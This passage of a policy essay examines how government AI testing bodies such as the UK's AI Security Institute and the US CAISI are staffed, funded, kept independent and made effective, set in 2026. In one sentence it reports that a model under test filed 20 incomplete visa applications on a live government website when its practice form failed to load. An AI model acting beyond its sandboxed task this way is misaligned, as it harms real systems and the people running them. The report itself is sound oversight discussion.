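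The staff figures conflict too. The Indian Express article gave "roughly 100 employees", which may count only technical staff, since AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Another reported total is about 250, but AISI's *About* page doesn't confirm it. The institute has certainly grown quickly, as its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 14 researchers when a minister answered Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

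The main difficulty with CAISI's budget is telling actual funding from proposals. CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST starts from a base of $11 million and requests $16 million more for 2027, a total of $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. The extra million seems to be an inflation adjustment across NIST's whole AI programme, which the budget submission counts separately.

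A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Even if the bill passes, Congress would normally have to appropriate the money separately. In November 2026 the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

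NIST also received $4.3 million from the General Services Administration in 2025 to modernise its IT. NIST records this as a transfer to its main research account, not as CAISI funding, so it shouldn't be added to the centre's budget.

### What $10 million buys

Suppose a new institute has $10 million a year and each employee costs $250,000, counting pay, pension, office space and travel. It can employ 40 people, but then it will have no money left for computing.

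We can estimate how much testing the body could do by assuming that a quarter of its staff are managers, lawyers, policy officials and support staff, and that the rest spend half their time testing models and half building new tests. We also assume that one thorough test takes 12 person-months, or six people working for two months.

| Set aside for computing | Employees | Technical staff | Tests a year | Computing per test |
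|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 15 on paper | None |
| $4 million | 24 | 18 | 9 | About $440,000 |
| $7 million | 12 | 9 | 4 or 5 | About $1.6 million |

An institute with $10 million can run twice as many tests if it spends $4 million on computing rather than $7 million, but the results may be less reliable. If it has to stop a test while the model's performance is still improving, as Claude Mythos Preview's was, it may underestimate how dangerous the model is. It would probably do better to test four or five models properly and publish a list of the ones it left out.

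NIST's plans for CAISI have a similar balance. Pay and benefits would account for $5.1 million (32%) of the $16 million increase. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, other services, utilities and equipment. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 if it gets the increase and four if it doesn't.

A government can improve these numbers by lending the institute computing power that the government already owns. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it may not have to pay for all its computing out of its £66 million. A company could also let the institute run its model for free, but the company could then decide how much testing the institute can do.

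### Competing with company salaries

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tops up civil service pay with a "technical allowance". In September 2026, a job advertisement for its Misuse Red Team, which tries to break models' safeguards, offered between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance adds £70,395. Pension contributions are calculated on the base salary alone, so the allowance costs the government less than an equal raise in base salary.

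The allowance could cause resentment, because a policy official on the same base salary without it would earn about half as much. Even with the allowance, AISI pays far less than the companies. The Indian Express reports that many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. CAISI offers less than AISI, with listed salaries of $169,279 for its most senior new posts, compared with about $195,000 at the top of AISI's scale.

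People who accept the lower pay want other benefits from the job. In its advertisement, AISI promises early access to unreleased models, influence on government and opportunities to publish. A minister who stops an institute from publishing therefore also makes it harder for the institute to recruit.

#### Tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods of public service before returning to better-paid work. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a whole career.

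Short tours cause high turnover. If every tour lasts two years, half the staff leave each year. If a new evaluator takes four months to become useful, an institute with 18 technical staff loses the work of three of them to training, compared with two if tours last three years. Some permanent engineers are worth having even if they are less eminent, because they will remember why a test was built in a certain way.

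The AI Security Institute (AISI) has lost some prominent people. By November 2026, its *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. CAISI has had more turnover at the top. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, it lost three heads in about a year, one of whom was pushed out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

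Security clearance makes short tours harder. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and an American, Xander Davies, helps lead its misuse red team. But the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London for a two-year tour might not qualify for even the lower levels until it ends. An institute that wants foreign experts needs enough unclassified work for them, and a few cleared colleagues who can take over when a test involves classified information.

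#### Secondees and academics

Secondees can arrive quickly, and their usual employer may keep paying them. AISI takes some staff this way, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs. But secondees later return to their employers, so someone on loan from one AI developer should never see a rival's unreleased model, which excludes them from much of a testing institute's work. It is safer to borrow staff from hospitals, banks and cyber-defence agencies.

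Part-time academics can bring rare knowledge without giving up their university posts. But teaching may leave them unavailable when a company offers access to a new model at a few days' notice. Their laboratories may also depend on grants from AI companies, so academics should declare those grants as well as their personal investments.

An institute can also fund research by people it does not employ. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the AI Security Institute and its partners, had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Grants suit long-term research better than urgent tests, since an outside laboratory may not be allowed to handle unreleased models.

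### Shares, recusal and the next job

Recruits from AI companies often own shares in them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution from new shares, a $10,000 stake would have grown to $2.25 million. Making recruits sell their shares can cost them far more than the pay cut does, and some good candidates will refuse.

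The alternative to selling a financial interest is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect it. US federal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that would affect their own finances, though it allows waivers and exemptions. Recusal can work for a junior evaluator who owns shares in one developer and tests another's models, although a bad result for the competitor might still raise the value of her shares. A director can't realistically avoid every decision about one of the largest AI companies, so directors should sell their interests in those companies.

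Recusal also works poorly for someone who takes a second job. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to what Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay at ARIA. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister how the government would protect companies' confidential information, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. The second question should be answered in writing before anyone is appointed. A body needs a different chair if AI is much of its agenda and the chair has to leave the room whenever AI comes up.

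The prospect of a future job can influence people as much as a past job. AISI's misuse red team shares its findings with Anthropic and OpenAI and may work alongside their staff, who could later offer its members jobs. The EU bars members of its Scientific Panel from working for AI providers, but only during their term. A testing institute could require evaluators to wait six months before joining a company whose unreleased models they have tested.

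Waiting periods cost money, because few people can afford six months without pay. In the 24-person institute above, two-year tours would mean 12 departures a year. If half of those people joined companies they had tested, and the institute covered their full cost of $250,000 a year for six months, it would spend $750,000 a year, which is more than the computing for one test costs. It could save some of this by moving people to other work for their last few months.

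The public cases don't show whether such rules keep testers impartial. Hogarth's sale removed a financial interest, but nobody can know whether he would have acted differently if he had kept the shares. An institute could collect better evidence itself by asking a second evaluator with no ties to the company to mark a sample of answers again, without knowing which model produced them. Comparing the two sets of marks would show whether former employees of a company consistently judge its models more leniently.

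### Rotating staff through operational work

An AI institute could send evaluators to work for a few months with people who handle real incidents, just as two of SAGE's modellers worked part-time in the Covid-19 Taskforce. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the UK's 2026 Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This unit would be an obvious place to send evaluators.

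An evaluator who has tried to reconstruct an agent's actions from incomplete logs will know which records developers should keep, and can design a test to check whether they do. An investigator who spends time at the institute could tell staff there which of their simulated attacks resemble real ones.

The risk comes after she returns, if the institute has to assess how well the unit dealt with an incident. She may not want to criticise people she worked with, especially if she hopes to go back. Repeated postings increase this reluctance because the unit's managers gain influence over her career. Holding an advisory and an operational post at the same time, as Jade Leung does, makes the two roles harder to tell apart.

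The institute should keep control of a seconded employee's pay, appraisal and promotion while she is away. For a couple of years after she returns, she should explain how the host unit works but take no part in judging its decisions. It also makes sense to send permanent staff first, since a six-month posting would use up a quarter of a temporary employee's two-year tour.

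## Protecting the body from being steered or ignored

Good staff don't guarantee influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI, the US testing centre, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Yet in 2026 it had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI models.

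### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI belongs to NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and has no statute of its own. The White House could therefore change CAISI's leadership, publications and reporting line without asking Congress.

In April, the White House pushed out the director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The reason is less certain. Some officials thought it was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June.

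On 5 May the Department of Commerce announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before release so government scientists could look for security flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was no longer on the department's website by 11 May. The department gave no explanation. Unnamed people later told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on model testing.

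President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. About a week later, the Journal's sources said officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order. In reply, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said Cairncross was doing excellent work and the whole administration was working closely together.

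Over the summer, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, who led the centre after Burns, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. CAISI and its tests probably had little effect on the outcome, though Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and outsiders can't know what persuaded each official.

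Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became acting director. By November the centre's staff had also received the request to report informally to the White House, which two unnamed former officials described in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the assessments had stopped.

The centre still publishes some work. In October it co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with two security agencies. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It can evidently still issue general guidance, but a company, or an official who favours it, would most want to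 suppress findings about that company's own model.

The departures and the missing web page are on record, but the evidence for the orders behind them comes largely from anonymous accounts. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over model testing. They may have been right about what he did, but they also had reasons to describe it unfavourably.

### Influenced advice and unheard advice

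Officials can steer an advisory body by changing its findings, holding them back or choosing who speaks for it. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a CAISI test result. But a director who has seen a predecessor lose the job in four days may soften a finding without being asked. As long as the assessments are unpublished, outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

A body can also do sound work that no one is required to consider. Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Even if no one had interfered with Fall, the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff could still have settled the dispute over Anthropic's models without reading the report from Fall's staff.

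Preventing an advisory body from being ignored requires a different remedy from preventing it from being steered. Congress could require the Department of Commerce to obtain CAISI's written assessment before restricting a model, while leaving the department free to disagree. In an emergency, the department could restrict the model first and obtain the assessment within a few days.

People who care mainly about competitiveness also have reasons to want a fixed procedure. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They feared that customers who could lose access to an American model overnight would choose a Chinese one, and they asked for a public framework based in statute.

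### Whether closeness to the President helps

Some people told the Associated Press that the centre's informal link to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models gives this argument some support, because the people who settled it had influence with the President and CAISI's director did not. In Britain, AISI's place in the Cabinet Office probably helped its directors' letter reach Andy Burnham.

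However, AISI could publish that letter, whereas CAISI had stopped publishing model assessments before it moved closer to the White House. If an official rewrote CAISI's findings on the way to the President, nobody outside the government could compare the two versions. An informal arrangement also leaves it unclear who may ask CAISI for work, who may edit the results and whether the commerce secretary sees them too.

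More money is uncertain, because the White House can request it but Congress decides whether to provide it. A short written agreement would preserve most of the benefit of access. It could let the director send findings directly to the President's staff, with identical copies to the commerce secretary and the relevant committees of Congress.

### A committee that advises and implements

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of office-holders who keep their main jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His three vice-chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department's research and the government's personnel office. The Vice President and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Gulf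 News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*).

The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

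The Force's other work is implementation. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House Accord, the companies' voluntary safety pledge. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes both jobs. The Force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, though it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

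#### What the combination gains

Speed is the most visible gain. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. The Force soon told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, and at its first meeting it put Michael in charge of designing the process. Hoefer (2026) describes these events in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

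The day after that meeting, CAISSI and the two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices ask companies to monitor models for unexpected activity, keep evidence, be ready to shut a model down and notify the government. The agencies had probably been working on the document for some time, so the Force wasn't solely responsible for its timing. Still, a panel of outsiders would have needed to persuade someone like Michael to act, whereas he was already at the Force's meeting.

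Office-holders can also check whether their agencies can carry out a recommendation. If Michael's staff can't process the reports they receive, he will find out early and can simplify the form before recommending that Congress make it compulsory.

#### What it risks

The Force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report incidents. Its members will have to judge whether voluntary reporting works, and one of them is building the voluntary system. Clayton and Cairncross will be in the same position with the Accord. If companies miss its deadlines, admitting this in the February report would mean criticising their own working group.

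Trump also gave the Force a promotional mission, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as well as the task of protecting Americans' interests. A finding that a leading US model needs months of extra testing would put these aims in conflict, and everyone who has to choose between them works for the same President.

The science advisers could provide a second opinion, but they aren't fully separate from the Force. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, is an external participant in the Force. The Associated Press reports that he also serves on Trump's technology advisory council, presumably the one writing the study. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. He is entitled to that view, but he shouldn't help both commission and write the study.

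Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to the choice of Clayton and Michael as leaders. He thinks it turns model safety into a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The presence of the FTC's chairman, whose agency protects consumers, answers part of this objection, but not the part about secrecy.

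A similar mixture of roles has appeared at department level. In November the Department of Justice announced its own task force as its main contact point with the Super Intelligence Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will organise the department's AI cases and also advise on laws that "promote SI innovation without burdensome regulation". It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in an AI case. This could prevent contradictory cases, but it gives a body with a view on regulation early notice of every prosecution it asks about.

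#### What it has issued since

On 3 December members of the Force met companies that had signed the Accord and agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

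These dates make it much easier to see whether companies are keeping a promise that had no timetable in September. They also fall before the Force's report is due, so the report could name any company that missed one. But the companies still choose their own auditors.

The White House statement about the meeting also said that officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries affecting cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. That may well be correct, but readers can't check it against a public technical report, and the companies that made the discoveries joined in the reassurance. CAISSI could have published the evidence under its own name.

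The Force can reduce the conflicts without giving up its speed. It could publish the science advisers' study unedited, before its own report, and ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to judge whether the Accord is working. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has a more basic complaint, that the Force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Without that authority, a new president could abolish the Force immediately on taking office.

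### Six safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards protects an advisory body against a particular kind of interference. None of them covers everything that happened to CAISI.

#### Statutory footing

If a statute establishes the body, only the legislature can abolish it or change its basic tasks. This would also help with recruitment, since few people leave a secure job for an office that might close within a year. But a statute doesn't make anyone listen to the body, and it makes flaws in the body's design harder to fix. If the drafters assign it both safety testing and industry promotion, that conflict of interest is harder to remove than if a minister had created it.

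#### Fixed terms

If the law lets the President dismiss a director only for misconduct or neglect, the director can deliver bad news without being fired for it. Such a law might have protected Burns. But the President could still choose a compliant director, or leave the post empty and rely on an acting head who lacks this protection.

In 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. CAISI's director is more junior, but a legal challenge to the protection could still succeed.

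#### A right to publish

This is the safeguard CAISI needed most in June. A statute could let the director publish assessments after giving the White House a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to identify material that would help an attacker. The five senators suggested a workable format when they asked the administration for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

Freedom-of-information law is a poor substitute. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

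Officials can undermine a right to publish by overusing classification, and a nervous director may choose not to publish. Companies may also withhold models from a body whose reports they dislike, so the right works best alongside a legal power to demand access.

#### A separate budget line

If the legislature sets aside money for the body by name, its parent department can't quietly spend it on something else. But the protection depends on the wording. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), CAISI's $10 million for 2026 came with the words "up to". That phrase sets a maximum but doesn't guarantee a minimum. "Not less than" would have protected the centre better, though no wording would stop the legislature from cutting the money.

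#### Reports to the legislature

A duty to report to Congress every six months would have quickly revealed that publication had stopped, because the director would have had to list the completed assessments and explain why none had been published. Instead, members of Congress began asking questions in August, about two months after the reported order.

The White House budget office normally reviews what agencies send to Congress, so the statute should require these reports to go directly to Congress. Even then, legislators from the President's party may decide not to pursue an awkward answer.

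#### A host ministry without a promotional mission

The Department of Commerce exists partly to create conditions for economic growth, and that mission can conflict with issuing a warning about an American company's product. A host department without that mission has less reason to play the warning down, but choosing one does not protect the body from pressure from above the department. White House officials removed Burns and reportedly ordered the halt to publication, and they could have given the same instructions to any other department.

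### Testing the safeguards on the proposals for CAISI

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put CAISI into law or move it.

| Proposal | Last known step | What it would give CAISI | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Unanimous committee approval on 25 June 2026 | A statute, permission for more funding until 2032, and a study of leaving NIST | The money itself |
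| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Introduced on 26 February 2026 | A statute and wider powers to hire technical experts | Its focus, since the bill also promotes innovation |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced by early July | A move out of NIST but within Commerce, and power to license outside auditors | Its influence, because companies need not follow the auditors' recommendations |
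| Transfer to the Department of Energy, War or State | Private discussions among lawmakers | A host outside Commerce | Its independence from the new host's aims |

The House bill has gone furthest, but any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. An earlier version of the Senate bill left committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but never became law.

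Transformer describes the House bill as letting CAISI do what it already does, with more stability and slightly more money. On that description, the bill would make it hard for a hostile president to close the centre, but wouldn't have saved Burns's job or kept the assessments public. Congress could fix this with two short clauses, one on the director's term and one on publishing assessments. It could add them before settling the budget, which took up much of the committee's discussion in June.

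The Great American AI Act would make CAISI more useful to companies and Congress, since every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing still has when companies hire their own evaluators. Licensing those evaluators is a plausible answer. But the draft bill would also override many state AI laws, and Democrats' objections to that provision all but ended the bill's chances in this Congress.

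The proposed moves deserve more scepticism. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and security expertise, but it also has an agreement to work with AI companies on supercomputing, and it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role. The Department of War buys AI systems, and the State Department might worry about how a finding would affect an ally. A standalone agency within Commerce would have more control over its staff and priorities than an office in NIST, but it would still answer to the commerce secretary.

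CAISI could also lose staff if it moved, as Ian Hogarth warned of British reorganisations. Since most of the pressure in 2026 came from the White House, it makes sense to settle the director's protection and the right to publish first, and to decide on the move after the proposed study is complete.

Some of the companies CAISI tests support strengthening it, including OpenAI, which has called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may sincerely want competent testers, but it may also prefer a civilian office, which can't block a release, to security officials, who might delay one. Congress can accept the case for a stronger CAISI while ensuring that companies have no say in its budget or its choice of director.

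### A statute without money

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had nearly all of these safeguards, but Congress still closed it. Congress created the office by statute in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work and chose the director for a six-year term. The office published its reports, had its own budget and did not answer to any ministry or to the President.

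Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget, but closing it was a visible way to keep the promise. Critics also complained that its reports took too long and that other organisations could do the work, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats. Congress stopped the funding, and the office shut in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists, but it has no staff or money.

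The law prevented the President from closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by order, but it could not prevent Congress from cutting off the office's funding. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and in 1995 those posts passed to Republicans, many of whom had never relied on its advice. The board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, which made the office formally bipartisan but did not give most members of Congress a reason to defend it.

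An AI body could reduce this risk by getting its funding for several years at a time, so that hostile legislators can't close it in a single year's budget. A levy on AI companies could also fund it. Legislators would then save less by cutting the body, but its income would depend on the industry it examines, and they could still repeal the levy. With either method, the body would still need support from both parties. The director of a new body should offer briefings to opposition legislators from the first year, because they may be writing its budget after the next election.

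## Writing proposals that are ambitious and can be carried out

An advisory body can keep its independence and budget and still achieve nothing if ministers turn down its proposals or officials can't carry them out. A large proposal does more if a government adopts it, but governments adopt large proposals less often and usually complete less of them. The UN's High-level Advisory Body, for example, succeeded much faster with its scientific panel than with its proposed fund.

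### A calculation with invented numbers

Advisers can estimate a proposal's expected effect by multiplying together its benefit if fully carried out, the chance that the government adopts it, and the share of it that officials then complete.

Suppose the advisers want a law that requires a licence to train a frontier model. They value full licensing at 100 points, give it a 10% chance of adoption and expect officials to carry out half of it, so its expected effect is 5 points. They could instead propose that developers report serious incidents. They value this at only 20 points, but they give it a 60% chance of adoption and expect officials to carry out nine-tenths of it, so its expected effect is 10.8 points.

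The advisers could also propose licensing and name incident reporting as the fallback. Ministers who have just refused a licensing scheme may find a reporting rule easy to accept. If that raises the rule's chance of being accepted to 80%, the pair is worth about 18 points.

| What the advisers offer | Calculation | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing only | 100 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 5 |
| Incident reporting only | 20 × 0.60 × 0.9 | 10.8 |
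| Both, and the fallback's chance rises to 0.80 | 5 + 0.90 × (20 × 0.80 × 0.9) | about 18 |
| Both, and the fallback's chance stays at 0.60 | 5 + 0.90 × (20 × 0.60 × 0.9) | 14.7 |
| Both, and the fallback's chance falls to 0.36 | 5 + 0.90 × (20 × 0.36 × 0.9) | 10.8 |

The 0.90 is the chance that ministers refuse licensing and turn to the fallback. Proposing licensing with incident reporting as the fallback beats proposing incident reporting alone, unless asking for licensing annoys ministers so much that the fallback's chance of being accepted drops below about 36%. More than half of the gain in the best case comes simply from having two attempts.

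The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. Half a licensing scheme may provide much less than half the benefit, because an office without inspectors could approve every application and falsely reassure the public. Ministers may also take the fallback to avoid a harder decision, then treat the problem as solved for years. The calculation also covers only a single round, although advisers have to go back to the same ministers with their next proposal.

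The probabilities are also guesses, usually made by people who like the proposal. A body could ask two officials who have taken similar measures through government to write down their estimates before seeing the advisers' figures.

### Making a proposal implementable

Advisers can't do much about a minister's politics, but they can write a proposal that officials know how to carry out. It should say who is responsible for the work, what legal authority, money and staff it needs, what the first step is, when the work is due, and how to tell when it is done.

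Recommendation 43 of Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, lacks nearly all of these. It asks the government to "procure smartly from the AI ecosystem" as a large customer that can shape the market. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reads "Agree. DSIT will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem", and says an update will follow that autumn. Nobody could object to this commitment or prove that the department had failed to meet it.

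A version that officials could carry out might require every new central government contract for a frontier AI system to make the supplier report serious safety incidents to the buyer within 72 hours. The details below are invented too.

| Element | Question it answers | Recommendation 43, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Who has to explain if nothing happens? | The Government Chief Commercial Officer |
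| Legal authority | Can the owner do this now? | Yes, under existing procurement law, because the duty is a term in a contract |
| Cost | How much, and from which budget? | £600,000 a year from the Cabinet Office |
| Staff | Who does the work? | Two contract lawyers, a commercial manager and two people to handle the reports |
| Deadline | When must it be in force? | 1 October 2027 |
| First step | What happens first? | Officials try a draft clause on two contracts due for renewal by 31 March 2027 |
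| Test of completion | How could an outsider tell? | An auditor picks 30 contracts signed after the deadline and finds the clause in all of them |

To fill in the table, advisers have to do some of the work of implementation. They need a lawyer to confirm the legal authority and a commercial manager to judge whether five people are enough.

The rewritten version has the drawback of being much narrower than the original. It does not help British start-ups that want to sell to the government, so advisers who care about them would need to make a separate recommendation. Advisers who always have to fill in the table may also start to favour proposals that are easy to specify. When nobody can yet specify a whole programme, advisers can specify its first step and the date on which a named person will decide what comes next.

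Vague recommendations sometimes lead to useful work anyway. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that by January 2026 British officials had developed faster tenders for AI products and a single point of contact for companies that want to sell them, and that the autumn Budget added £80 million for buying research and development from British firms. Officials wanted to do these things, though, and a precise recommendation matters more when they don't.

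In *Presidential Reform Commissions*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares two attempts to reform the US government. It says the Grace Commission under Ronald Reagan accomplished very little, while Bill Clinton's Reinventing Government initiative led to far-reaching reforms. It advises reformers to recruit staff from inside the executive branch as well as from business and, more importantly, to have a detailed plan for implementing their recommendations. Two initiatives under different presidents aren't enough to isolate the effect of a plan, but the advice fits what King and Crewe found in Britain's policy failures.

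### An adviser who stayed to deliver

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a good test because its author also worked on delivering it. Ministers commissioned Matt Clifford, the chair of the research agency ARIA, within days of winning the 2024 election, and he led the review from July to September. When the government published his 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025, it also made him the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The UK government (2025) said this unpaid post would include working with ministers to deliver the plan.

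Ministers agreed to 47 of the recommendations and partly agreed to two. They answered the last one, on copyright rules for text and data mining, with a consultation.

"Agree" covered a wide range of commitments. Clifford wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation. Ministers agreed, but said departments would "request" such reports from regulators with significant AI activities. Six recommendations on the National Data Library, a scheme to open up public data, got the same reply, that the department would explore how to take them forward.

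Ministers promised more for AISI than Clifford had requested. He recommended that they continue to support and expand the institute, and they replied that they also intended to make it a statutory body. The institute received the money but was still not a statutory body at the end of November 2026. Ministers could provide the money in a spending review, whereas a statute needs time in Parliament.

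The UK government's progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) counted 38 of the 50 actions as met a year after the plan was published. Progress was slower on regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026). One unfinished item was a "sandbox" in which companies could try, under supervision, AI products that current rules hold back. Ministers had asked for evidence on the idea but had not opened the sandbox.

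Parts of the plan made substantial progress. By January 2026, AI was assisting with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service. According to UK government figures, national AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops (a measure of calculating speed) between 2024 and 2025, reaching 5% of the 2030 target of 420. In *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke doubt that Britain has the energy supply and hardware the plan needs.

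The plan also called for AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get easier access to power and planning approval. The government had designated five by January 2026, and said one in North East England could attract up to £20 billion. The blogger europeanpowell, in *Zoned by the Applicants*, reports that this was an official estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity, and that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the designation. He advised on the report behind these findings, Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026), which campaigns for a pause on new zones, so he isn't neutral. But if his account is right, ministers could complete the action just by announcing a zone. A target based on megawatts of new capacity in operation would have been harder to meet.

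Clifford stepped down at the end of July 2025, about halfway through his planned year. In Capacity's *Starmer's AI adviser exits after 6 months* (2025), he describes his time in Downing Street as "first writing and then delivering" the plan, and credits the personal investment of Keir Starmer and Peter Kyle. An author who stays to help deliver a plan can explain what he meant and notice when a department weakens it. But according to europeanpowell, Clifford's meetings don't appear in the government's transparency releases, so outsiders can't see who tried to influence him while he was both the plan's author and a government adviser.

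Work continued after Clifford left. Independent sector "champions", whom he had also recommended, published their plans for AI adoption in June 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) page was updated in November. By then Andy Burnham had broken up the department that owned most of the recommendations and given AI strategy to his new taskforce. Proposals should therefore assign each action to a post that someone will inherit, and require the successor to publicly confirm or drop any unfinished action.

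### Advice with the law already drafted

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, had 15 members from government, universities and companies including Amazon, Google and Oracle. It went further than Clifford by attaching draft legislation to its recommendations, so a congressional aide who liked an idea could start from the commission's text.

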